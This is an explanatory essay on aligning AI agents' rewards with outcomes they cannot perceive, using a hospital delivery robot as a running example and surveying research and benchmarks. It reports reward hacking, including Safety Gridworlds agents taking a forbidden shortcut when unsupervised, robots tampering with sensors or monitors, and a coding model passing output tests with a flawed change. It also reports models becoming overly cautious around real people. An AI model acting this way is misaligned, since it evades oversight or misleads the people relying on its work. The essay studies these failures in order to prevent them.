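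The argument fails without structural alignment. Suppose the hospital tests its robot in corridors, where it goes ahead at ambiguous readings, half the time at walking pace and half the time at full speed. The risk of injury is 0.02 percent at walking pace and 0.18 percent at full speed. If $x$ records that the robot went ahead but not how fast, the designer will base the reward on the average risk, 0.1 percent. A robot that gains time by driving fast will then always do so, and the true risk will be 0.18 percent, which is just high enough to make stopping the better choice. Including speed in $x$ solves this problem because the robot can then learn that going ahead is much riskier at full speed than at walking pace.

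Shapiro and Gervasio state that structural alignment is always possible, since $x$ can be the full set of the agent's observations and actions. Elementary probability shows why. Let $x$ be the complete record of what the agent sensed and did, and $y$ everything else that matters to the user. The probability of both together is a product of two factors,

$$P_f(x,y)=e(x,y)\,c_f(x).$$

Here $e$ collects all the probabilities that come from the environment, and $c_f(x)$ is the probability that rule $f$ would choose the recorded actions, given the recorded observations. The rule enters only through $c_f$, which does not depend on $y$, so $c_f$ cancels when the designer calculates the probability of $y$ given $x$. The expected utility for a given record is therefore the same whichever rule produced it.

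This assumes that the agent affects the world only through its recorded actions. If the hospital announces that its robot always gives way, staff may step in front of it before it has taken any action. The rule would then affect the risk directly, and the factorisation would no longer hold.

### What to charge the hospital robot

In the hospital model, an ambiguous reading leaves the robot two options, and it can identify both the reading and its own action. The designer needs a charge for each. Going ahead leads to an injury 1 percent of the time, and the relative value of the injured state, which covers its lasting effects, is −1,008.3. The expected loss is

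$$0.01\times 1008.3\approx 10.1.$$

About 10 of this comes from the injury itself, and the rest from deliveries missed in the meantime. Waiting loses an average of two minutes of deliveries, worth 1.7. A robot that picks the smaller charge will stop, as the hospital wants, although neither charge is stated in terms of injury.

A robot that plans ahead needs slightly different numbers, because it already counts the minutes it loses by waiting. It should receive a reward of 1 for each minute spent delivering and lose 10 each time it goes ahead, with no separate penalty for waiting. If it counts minutes with an injured visitor as ordinary waiting, it calculates a score of 0.833 per minute for always stopping and 0 for always going ahead, exactly matching the hospital's scores. Without the penalty for going ahead, it would calculate 0.99 for always going ahead.

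For this decision, a rough estimate of the charge is enough to produce the right behaviour. The robot stops if the charge for going ahead is above 1.7, so the designer could underestimate the risk by a factor of almost six without changing what the robot does. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues ask more generally when imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating a decision to an AI system.

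It would not be good enough in the corridors, where the risk is 0.1 percent and the charge about 1.0. An estimate of one-sixth the true risk would do no harm there, since the robot should go ahead anyway, but an estimate of twice the true risk would wrongly make it stop.

### The cost of assessing every situation

To set the rewards, Shapiro and Gervasio propose "simultaneous assessment experiments", in which the agent registers a situation in its own terms while the user judges the same situation in theirs. In the hospital, a nurse could follow the robot and note what happened after it acted on each ambiguous reading. The reward for each combination of reading and action would be the average utility the nurse assigned to its outcomes.

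The obstacle is the number of situations to assess. If the robot has ten possible percepts and three possible actions each minute, there are more than $10^{88}$ possible records of a single hour. No nurse could assess them all, and almost none would occur twice. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that the assessment "can become quite large" without good surrogate features, which are things the agent can measure that carry information about the outcomes it can't measure.

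Good surrogates make the task manageable. Suppose the hospital is satisfied that injuries depend only on the robot's location (corridor or ward), its reading (clear, ambiguous or blocked) and its action (go ahead or stop). The hospital then has twelve situations to assess. Every further yes-or-no feature doubles that number, so the hospital has to judge which features it can leave out. The corridor example shows what happens if it wrongly leaves out speed.

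Restricting the agent's options also helps, because a designer who fixes most of the robot's behaviour by rule has fewer rewards to assess. A hospital could require the robot to brake for anything it recognises as a person, and use rewards only for ambiguous readings. In the driving experiments, a program that allowed every feasible action in every situation contained over 20,000 combinations of state and action, while the hand-written program had 24. Shapiro and Gervasio were measuring how fast the agents learned, and the agent with the smaller program learned about a hundred times faster.

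### The "be all you can be" guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio argue that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and that the user knows this before the agent has learned anything about its environment. They call this the "be all you can be" guarantee. If they are right, a hospital could decide whether to trust a learning robot by examining its reward, without having to predict every action it might learn.

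The guarantee is about effort more than results. A robot that cannot distinguish corridors from wards is fully aligned if it stops at every ambiguous reading, and it scores 0.833. A robot with a map is also fully aligned and scores 0.866. A robot with no range sensor could also be aligned, but the best it could do for the hospital might be to stay parked. Shapiro and Schachter add distinctions that let a user rank the expected quality of agents' behaviour, which a buyer would need when choosing among aligned agents.

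It also depends on the assessed expectations remaining true. Suppose the hospital assesses the risk in quiet corridors at 0.1 percent and then opens a clinic there, which raises the risk to 1 percent. The robot keeps going ahead and receives a reward of about 0.9 per minute, while the hospital's score for the same behaviour is 0. The robot's reward is unchanged but no longer equals the user's expected utility.

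Shapiro and Gervasio's guarantee also requires the agent to be good at maximising its reward. Sorg and colleagues' birds planned only a few steps ahead, and they scored higher on the designer's measure when their reward differed from it. For agents like these, matching reward to expected utility is not always the best design. Shapiro and Gervasio's driving agent learns from long experience, and they report a proof that its learning converges under standard assumptions. Their guarantee is therefore more plausible for that agent than for one that has to plan quickly with a poor model.

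### When the reward covers only some of what matters

The goldfish driver shows how an agent can neglect something its reward omits. Its reward penalised changes in speed but had no term for following distance. The easiest way to avoid manoeuvres was to let the gap shrink, so it tended to creep up on the car in front and had the shortest following distance of all the drivers.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, giving a robot an objective that omits some of what a person values leads to unlimited losses. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and the person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a constraint $C(s)\le 0$ rules out states $s$ in which too many attributes are high at once. The person can give the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot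 then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designer's objective is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is their sum. The illustrative figures below show the system starting with low revenue and engagement, then shifting resources toward them.

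| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the utility rise together, so a designer who tested the system early would conclude that the proxy worked. The utility begins to fall once all four amounts are equal. The last step in the table raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers the utility by almost 2.

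Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the process settles at some state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This is disastrous only if the minimum is low enough. In the example, the omitted amounts end at zero, and the loss is limited.

Their main theorem concerns the set of feasible states whose utility is at least $u$. Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then optimizing any increasing proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.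 A typical way to meet the compactness condition is through diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less utility and the gain eventually approaches zero.

This seems to contradict Shapiro and Gervasio's claim that alignment is always possible, but the two results start from different assumptions. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot affects the person's utility through attributes missing from its reward, so structural alignment fails by construction. They assume that listing everything a person cares about is impractical, and Shapiro and Gervasio face the same difficulty in the effort of assessment. The hospital's surrogate charge of 10.1 avoids the omission by including injury in the reward, even though the robot cannot sense injury.

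How far the theorem applies to a hospital robot depends on whether the things the hospital values compete with each other. Speed and safety compete at corners, but a robot that gets stuck less often both delivers more linen and leaves the corridor clear for patients. The model excludes such joint improvements once all the resources are in use. A delivery robot also has limited power to rearrange a hospital, and its designer will usually stop improving it long before the proxy reaches its maximum.

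Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies:

- The robot could leave every attribute outside the proxy exactly as it was. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.
- The person could revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource.

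In the table, revision would mean pursuing revenue and engagement until all four amounts reach 5, then switching the optimiser off. The proof that this works assumes the robot is efficient, meaning it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something on the proxy. Otherwise the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes the robot changes the world only a little between revisions. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state, under further assumptions about the shape of $U$ and $C$.

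Revising the objective only works if the person can see how the omitted attributes are changing. In the model, the person observes the whole state at each interval. A hospital would need some way to learn how many people were hurt that month, and reports from people who had been misled would not help.

### One reading, many situations

*What You See Isn’t Always What You Want*, an essay by Alex Turner, argues that even a perfect judge would have too little information to meaningfully rate how good each image from an agent's camera is. Many states of the world can produce the same image. A black image might mean that the lights are off or that someone has covered the lens, and a picture of people dying might be a skilful fake. This argument does not depend on shared resources.

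Turner gives the example of an agent that earns reward for the number of blue pixels it sees. It could look at blue objects, but with enough freedom it would earn more by showing itself a solid blue picture forever. Which it does depends on what the environment allows as well as on the reward function, and Turner concludes that alignment is a property of "a reward function in an environment".

A hospital could make this mistake by rewarding its robot for every minute with a clear range reading, assuming that a robot with clear space around it hurts nobody. The robot could earn the maximum reward by parking with its sensor facing an empty alcove. The charge of 10.1 has a similar weakness. If the robot could change how it processes its readings so that fewer counted as ambiguous, it would incur the charge less often and injure just as many people. Shapiro and Gervasio's conditions rule this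 out, but only if $x$ includes the changes the robot makes to its own processing. A simpler precaution is to prevent the robot from changing its processing.

Turner limits the argument to rewards that grade the current observation or a fairly small number of recent ones, and the difficulty disappears if the agent can observe the full state. Because the argument does not cover methods that grade whole sequences of observations, it is compatible with Shapiro and Gervasio's proof, which allows the reward to depend on the complete record. But the designer still has to calculate $E[U\mid x]$, which requires a good model of how the environment behaves.

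One reader of the essay suggested basing the reward on the agent's internal model of the world instead of its observations. An agent whose model included injured people would gain nothing from looking away from them. A hospital robot would need a model with a variable for injury and enough evidence to estimate it, and a robot with only a range sensor has neither.

### Passing the test and missing the intent

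Recommender systems are the most widespread working examples. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes their failures from those such as fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the software did its job badly. A recommender that promotes addictive or polarising content because people click on it is meeting its objective, but that objective leaves out what users and society value. Better machine learning should reduce crashes, but it makes a recommender better at maximising the wrong measure.

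Robots controlled by today's leading models can also fail this way. If Zhu and colleagues had checked only the cup's final position, they would have counted as a success the harmful run in which GPT-6 Astra carried milk over a power strip.

Software agents that spend money have produced similar cases. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses the term "errant tool problem" for agents that exceed a user's wishes. It cites a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees, and an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. A log of completed purchases would record the egg order as a success. Both cases show that task completion is a poor proxy for whether the customer got what they wanted, but neither establishes that the software was exploiting a score, since an ordinary mistake would look the same from outside.

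*User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (Saisubramanian, 2024) identifies the same weakness in how engineers evaluate robots. Measuring how clean a household cleaning robot leaves the floor may not reveal that it also sprays water on the power sockets.

### Learning penalties for side effects

If a robot's model leaves out something the user cares about, the robot can learn about it from the user's complaints. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) tests several ways of doing this. In its main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything needed for that job, but not that pushing the box over a rug makes the rug dirty.

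The robot first collects feedback about which actions cause side effects. It then trains a statistical model to predict the penalty for actions without feedback, and replans to keep the penalty low. The original task takes priority, but the user can set a slack, the amount of task performance the robot may give up. If the fastest route takes 20 units of time and the fastest route that avoids the rug takes 26, the robot needs a slack of 6 to keep the rug clean. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the minimum slack this way, by solving the task with and without the actions that cause side effects and comparing the results.

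The simulations used grids of 15 by 15 squares. Pushing the box carried a penalty of 10 on surfaces where the damage was severe and 5 where it was mild. In a second task, a car could cross each square slowly at a cost of 2 or quickly at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle splashed water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. Each task had five layouts, and the results were averages over 100 trials.

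| Feedback | What the person does | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Watches the robot, stops it and names a better action | Needed few samples |
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction with 500 samples |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | Large reduction with 500 samples |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | Less effective, as mild effects went unreported |
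| Demonstration | Performs the whole task a few times | Did not always reduce the penalty, even with more demonstrations |

Corrections were efficient because each one specified what the robot should do in a situation it had reached, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations gave it no information about places the demonstrator never visited. The robot also treated any difference between its own plan and the demonstration as a sign of a side effect, although people have many other reasons for choosing a route.

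A more basic limit is that feedback can teach a robot to avoid a side effect only if something in the robot's description of the world is related to that effect. The box-pushing robot already recorded the type of surface it was on and only had to learn that the surface mattered. Without that feature, it could not have distinguished rug from bare floor, and a complaint about one would have applied to both. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one of the robot's states corresponds to several real situations. Shapiro and Gervasio reached the same solution in a different way, and the hospital's charge of 10.1 is an example of it.

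Hadfield-Menell describes a related result for a robot that follows a person's orders while learning what the person prefers. If the robot's model of those preferences omits something the person cares about, the robot will sometimes take worse actions than necessary, and this will continue indefinitely because more orders do not correct the omission.

A robot can also learn the wrong reward function from good feedback. Saisubramanian points out that several reward functions may fit the same demonstrations, so a robot can learn one that only happens to agree with the intended reward during training. One remedy is to have the robot explain its learned reward and ask a person to check the explanations during learning.

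These methods suit a hospital's minor complaints, such as scuffed floors or a trolley blocking a doorway. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their approach to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, always follow from the same action, and can be observed immediately. Putting the task ahead of avoiding side effects would be wrong when the side effect is an injury. A 1 percent chance of hurting someone also falls outside these restrictions, because the harm is serious and doesn't always follow from the action.

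### Changing the environment

Saisubramanian and colleagues' other approach leaves the robot's model unchanged. A person looks at samples of the robot's planned behaviour, estimates the side effects, and makes small changes to the robot's surroundings. Someone who cares about the rug could cover it or move it. The robot then replans for the new layout without representing dirt.

This works even if the robot has no feature related to the problem, and it can remove side effects that no plan could have avoided in the original layout. People must be able and willing to change the environment, and someone must be able to predict the robot's behaviour from the samples. Amazon has made such changes to help its warehouse robots do their own jobs, such as covering skylights to reduce glare. Saisubramanian and colleagues also cite studies in which users were generally willing to make minor changes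 to prevent side effects.

A hospital could mark a lane for the robot along one wall and move the visitors' chairs to the other side. Suppose this lowers the risk of going ahead in wards from 1.9 percent to 0.1 percent. A robot with a fixed charge of about 19 for going ahead in a ward will still stop, and deliveries will be lost, unless the hospital lowers the charge to about 1.0. The hospital therefore has to reassess the charge whenever it changes the environment. If the lane later disappears and the charge stays at 1.0, the robot will keep going ahead and hurt people.

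### Rewards that exist but go unobserved

Sometimes a robot receives the user's judgement on only part of its work. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while the owner is away, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. The paper separates the environment, which always generates a reward, from a monitor, which determines whether the agent observes it. At each step the agent receives either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "no reward observed". Its task is to maximise all the environment's rewards, including those it never observes.

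A robot that relies on monitors for feedback faces a problem very close to that of an external objective. Parisi and colleagues note that the robot should not take a lack of feedback to mean that all behaviour is equally good, and should not avoid or damage its monitors to escape bad feedback. Sometimes it should seek out monitoring, for example by trying a new route while a nurse is present.

Ordinary learning methods handle this badly. Many encourage exploration by assuming unknown rewards are high until the agent has tried them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away. The agent can observe what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, and it is penalized for pressing it. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It never presses the button, so it never learns that the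 other coin is worth more.

Some rewards may never be observable. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) recommend assuming the worst about such rewards. In their example, an agent can go up to reach gold, right to reach a snake, or left to something it can never observe, which may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough attempts to find out what is on the left, the agent rules out going there and takes the gold. But an agent that becomes pessimistic too soon will give up on rewards it could have observed with more effort. Their algorithm therefore alternates between acting on its current estimates and looking for rewards it has not yet seen. They prove a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, and it learned faster than an earlier method on more than four dozen test problems.

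Assuming the worst can make an agent too cautious. If nobody ever monitors the hospital's corridors, a robot following this principle must treat every ambiguous reading there as a certain injury. It will always stop and score 0.833, although going ahead would score 0.899 at the true risk of 0.1 percent. The hospital loses deliveries because it lacks information, but that is easier to accept than injuries.

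A robot can avoid some of this loss by generalising from places where people do monitor it. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 by 10 grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it does not always observe these rewards. The researchers trained a neural network on the observed rewards to predict the missing ones. With these predictions, the robot behaved almost optimally, even in settings where an agent that treats every state separately could never learn what to do. Replacing missing rewards with zero, or discarding the steps where they were missing, could lead to worse behaviour.

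The predictions can also be wrong, a problem that Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralisation. A hospital robot that learned about ambiguous readings among healthy visitors might apply the same estimates on a ward for frail patients. To address this, they train several networks, draw $N$ of them at random and improve the control rule according to the average of the $k$ worst predictions. When $k$ equals $N$, the average includes every drawn prediction and adds no caution. A smaller $k$ makes the robot more cautious. The networks' predictions tend to differ most in situations unlike those in their training data, so the robot is more cautious mainly where it has little evidence. The method will not catch a mistake that all the networks make.

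Much of this theory assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it reveals either the correct reward or nothing. Incident reports often break that assumption. If a visitor is bruised and tells nobody, the hospital's records show a trip without an injury, and a robot trained on them receives a reward for a harmless delivery. The hospital should instead record a trip with no reported injury as unobserved unless someone has checked. If a nurse checked a random tenth of the times the robot went ahead, the robot would have far fewer rewards to learn from, but those rewards would reflect most of the bruises in that tenth that visitors would not have reported themselves.

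## How is an agent tested against an outcome it cannot perceive?

Any test against an external objective needs evidence from a source other than the agent. For example, a nurse who checks on visitors after the robot has passed can find a bruised ankle that the robot's log cannot show. Evaluators get this evidence from instruments that are present only during the test, from artificial worlds whose full state they know, from records that police and other outsiders keep, and from people who inspect the finished work.

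### Measuring a collision

Some factory robots work beside people without a fence and occasionally bump into them. The robots cannot sense whether this hurts, so engineers run them into a measuring device and compare the reading with what volunteers could bear.

DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned the best-known study from the University of Mainz. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers held volunteers still in a test jig and pressed on 29 points on the body with a flat, round-edged piece of metal measuring 1.4 square centimetres. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) adds that the 100 volunteers pushed a button when they reached their pain threshold.

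People differ, so the study produced a spread of thresholds for each point. Safety standards use values picked from that spread, and the choice was partly a value judgement. A limit at the median would let a robot hurt half the volunteers, while a limit that spared all of them might make the robot too slow to be worth buying. According to The Robot Report, a team at Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, considered the onset of pain too strict a limit and wanted to find the loads that cause bruising or swelling. The institute's slides (Fraunhofer IFF, 2019) describe hitting volunteers with a pendulum to imitate impacts and pressing them with the Mainz instrument to imitate clamping.

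The limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates that material. Pressure and force have separate limits. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, explains that pressure matters most for sharp edges and force for broad or padded surfaces. The standard also distinguishes between a robot clamping a body part and pushing one that can move away.

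To run the test, an engineer works out where the robot could hit someone and on which part of the body, then fixes the measuring device where the collision would happen. Drives & Controls' *Kit ensures that human-robot interactions are safe* describes a commercial version with nine interchangeable springs of different stiffness, which represent different parts of the body, and films that show where the pressure was highest. The robot makes its normal movement and strikes the device. If the reading is above the limit for that part of the body, the engineer slows or pads the robot and repeats the test.

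The pressure a given force produces depends heavily on the contact area. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, examine Class I, a new category in the 2025 standard for arms that weigh at most 10 kilograms, move at most 250 millimetres per second and press with at most 50 newtons. In the Mainz data, 50 newtons is below the pain limit everywhere on the body. That force produces about 36 newtons per square centimetre over the Mainz test surface, but 100 over an area of half a square centimetre. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the standard specifies a minimum area of half a square centimetre in one part and one square centimetre in another, and they ask for a clarification.

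A robot qualifies for Class I based on the most it can physically do, not counting limits set by software. This is useful evidence about an outcome the robot can't perceive, because the arm stays weak and slow even when its percepts are wrong. The hospital robot would probably not qualify, since a mobile robot's base counts toward its weight. The whole application needs testing too, because the same arm is far more dangerous when it holds a blade. StandICT.eu, summarizing an American report on test methods, says nobody should consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box", because it is only one component.

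For the hospital, a contact test could show whether a bump on the ankle would hurt a typical volunteer, but not how often bumps happen. Because the device measures only the push, the test would also miss the risk that a gentle push makes a frail patient fall and break a hip.

### Test worlds with a hidden score

In a simulated world, the tester knows the full state, including everything the agent's sensors miss. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses this systematically in a set of small grid environments for learning agents. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent does not receive and which expresses what the designer really wanted.

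In one environment, the agent can take a shortcut to its goal. It loses reward for doing so if a supervisor is present, but not if the supervisor is away. The performance function deducts points in both cases. The two learning agents in the study took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away, so they earned high rewards but scored poorly on the performance function. Parisi and colleagues' household robot is in the same situation when it spills water while its owner is out.

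The robots in newer tests often have no reward function to compare with the hidden score. The language models that control them receive an instruction and camera images, and the tester judges what the robot then does. Zhu and colleagues, whose labels for harm and success came up earlier, built their robot-arm tasks around five sources of danger:

- The instruction itself is harmful.
- The obvious plan is dangerous, for example because a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster.
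- Something unexpected happens, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell toward it.
- A note in the scene tells the robot to put a power bank in water.
- The robot has to remember an earlier round. It moves a pan that is being heated, and the user later asks it to put the pan in their hands.

The hot pan is the closest match to an outcome the agent can't sense, since it can look just like a cold one. The tester knows it is hot because they wrote the scene. Across six leading models without the added safety layer, harm rates ranged from about 9 to 77 percent.

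Zhu and colleagues also repeated a small set of tasks on a physical robot. Some models became overly cautious when real people were nearby, although they had carried on smoothly in similar simulated scenes. They call this difference the Human-Presence Gap. A buyer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how much work those models would do around people. The buyer could as easily have underestimated it, and the simulation alone would not have revealed either error.

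### Crash and injury records

Robotaxis have produced an unusually detailed public record of harm. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

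| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death or serious injury | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

The cars do not have to recognise injuries for this comparison to work. American regulators require the operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor ones. When a report alleges a serious injury or a death, Waymo requests the police report. It counts the crash if the police recorded anyone, inside or outside its own car, as killed or incapacitated, regardless of who was at fault.

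The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi's record is like one driver's, so comparing it with crashes per mile would make the robotaxi look twice as bad as it is.

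Another adjustment favours Waymo. An estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company raises the human rate for injuries of any severity to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The company does not make this correction to the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

The comparison's omissions are better grounds for criticism. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That answer is fair for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it does not help a passenger who could get a lift from a careful friend instead. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets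 much snow.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police data also omit vehicles that were not touched, so the comparison is consistent, but Waymo's count does not include a cyclist hit by a driver who swerved around a stopped robotaxi, or a patient in an ambulance stuck behind one.

Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data for others to check. Some bias is likely to remain. To explain the result on serious injuries, it would have to make the human rate more than six times too high, even after allowing for chance in a count of only three. That seems very unlikely, so the record is strong evidence that these cars injure people less often than average drivers do in those areas. The evidence is weaker for other roads and other comparisons.

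A hospital could build a similar record by comparing the robot with porters who push trolleys along the same corridors at the same hours. It would need to look equally hard for injuries caused by the robot and by the porters. If staff report every bump from the robot but don't report bumps from colleagues, the robot will look worse than it is.

### Judging finished work

Users judge a software agent by whether its work is good enough to accept, which the agent cannot perceive. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a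 reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so the evaluators now judge it as a whole and explain their verdict in writing. According to Scale Labs, whose staff run the evaluations, three people judge each piece, the majority decides, and agreement is 94.4 percent. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects when the index appeared. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of the work would have agreed 95 percent of the time.

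Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last two scores correspond to 20 and 15 successes out of 240 projects, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for the newer Fable 5.2.

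The same update shows why the judge needs evidence of its own. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of the result. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers tuned the judge so that its overall acceptance rate for earlier agents matched the human judges' rate, then tried it on two newer models.

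| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it could not measure how often clients would be satisfied. The researchers attribute this to the judge and the agents both having trouble operating professional software, which the judge must do to check a 3D model. An evaluator that shares an agent's weaknesses is a poor source of independent evidence about the agent's work.

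In programming, the usual test is to run the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the research organisation METR in which models with high scores on such tests often wrote changes that a project's maintainers would not have accepted. Maintainers decide what goes into a shared codebase and have to work with it afterwards.

A test of a program's output can miss a defect in its code, as one of Lu and colleagues' own tasks shows. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text as before, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer treated this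 as a reason to reject the change.

FrontierCode, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built for the coding company Cognition, turns such judgements into grading criteria. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would block acceptance. Automated tests and language models then apply the criteria. For example, any tests that an agent writes must fail on the original faulty code, which shows that they can detect the fault. Each task's creator also checks for weak criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution.

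Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard with larger tasks, 43 percent more blocking criteria and more attention to thoroughness. An agent can now lose credit if it fixes a bug where the user pointed it out but leaves the same bug in neighbouring code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent at launch and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. Anthropic later reported 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2. The share of solutions that a maintainer would accept is at least as high as the score, because a solution with a blocking fault scores zero and one without may still lose points for matters such as style.

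Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because closer review found subtle errors. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole in code already in use. Human acceptance is good evidence of what users want, but users may accept work without noticing everything that matters to them.

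The standard also depends on who is judging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### How many harmless trials are enough?

Even a good source of evidence can provide too little of it. Because serious harm is rare, an evaluator would expect to see none in a short test run, whether the agent is safe or moderately dangerous.

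Suppose that each time the hospital robot goes ahead at an ambiguous reading, it injures someone with probability $p$, independently of the other times. The chance of $n$ harmless go-aheads in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

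If the true risk were higher than $3/n$, the robot would have needed more luck than that to keep its record clean.

The hospital needs about 30,000 harmless go-aheads to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cause an injury. At one ambiguous reading every ten minutes, that takes 208 days of continuous running. If the true risk were exactly 1 in 10,000, the trial would injure three people on average. One injury would raise the required number of go-aheads to about 47,000, or 329 days.

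A less demanding claim needs much less evidence. By the hospital's utilities, going ahead is better than waiting if the risk of injury is below about 0.17 percent, and 1,800 harmless go-aheads, which take less than two weeks, are enough to show that it is. But in the corridors, where the true risk is 0.1 percent and the robot should go ahead, it has only a 17 percent chance of completing 1,800 go-aheads without hurting anyone. A hospital that requires an injury-free trial of that length will usually reject a robot that is good enough by the hospital's own utilities. A longer trial that allows a few injuries would be less likely to reject such a robot, but would put more people at risk.

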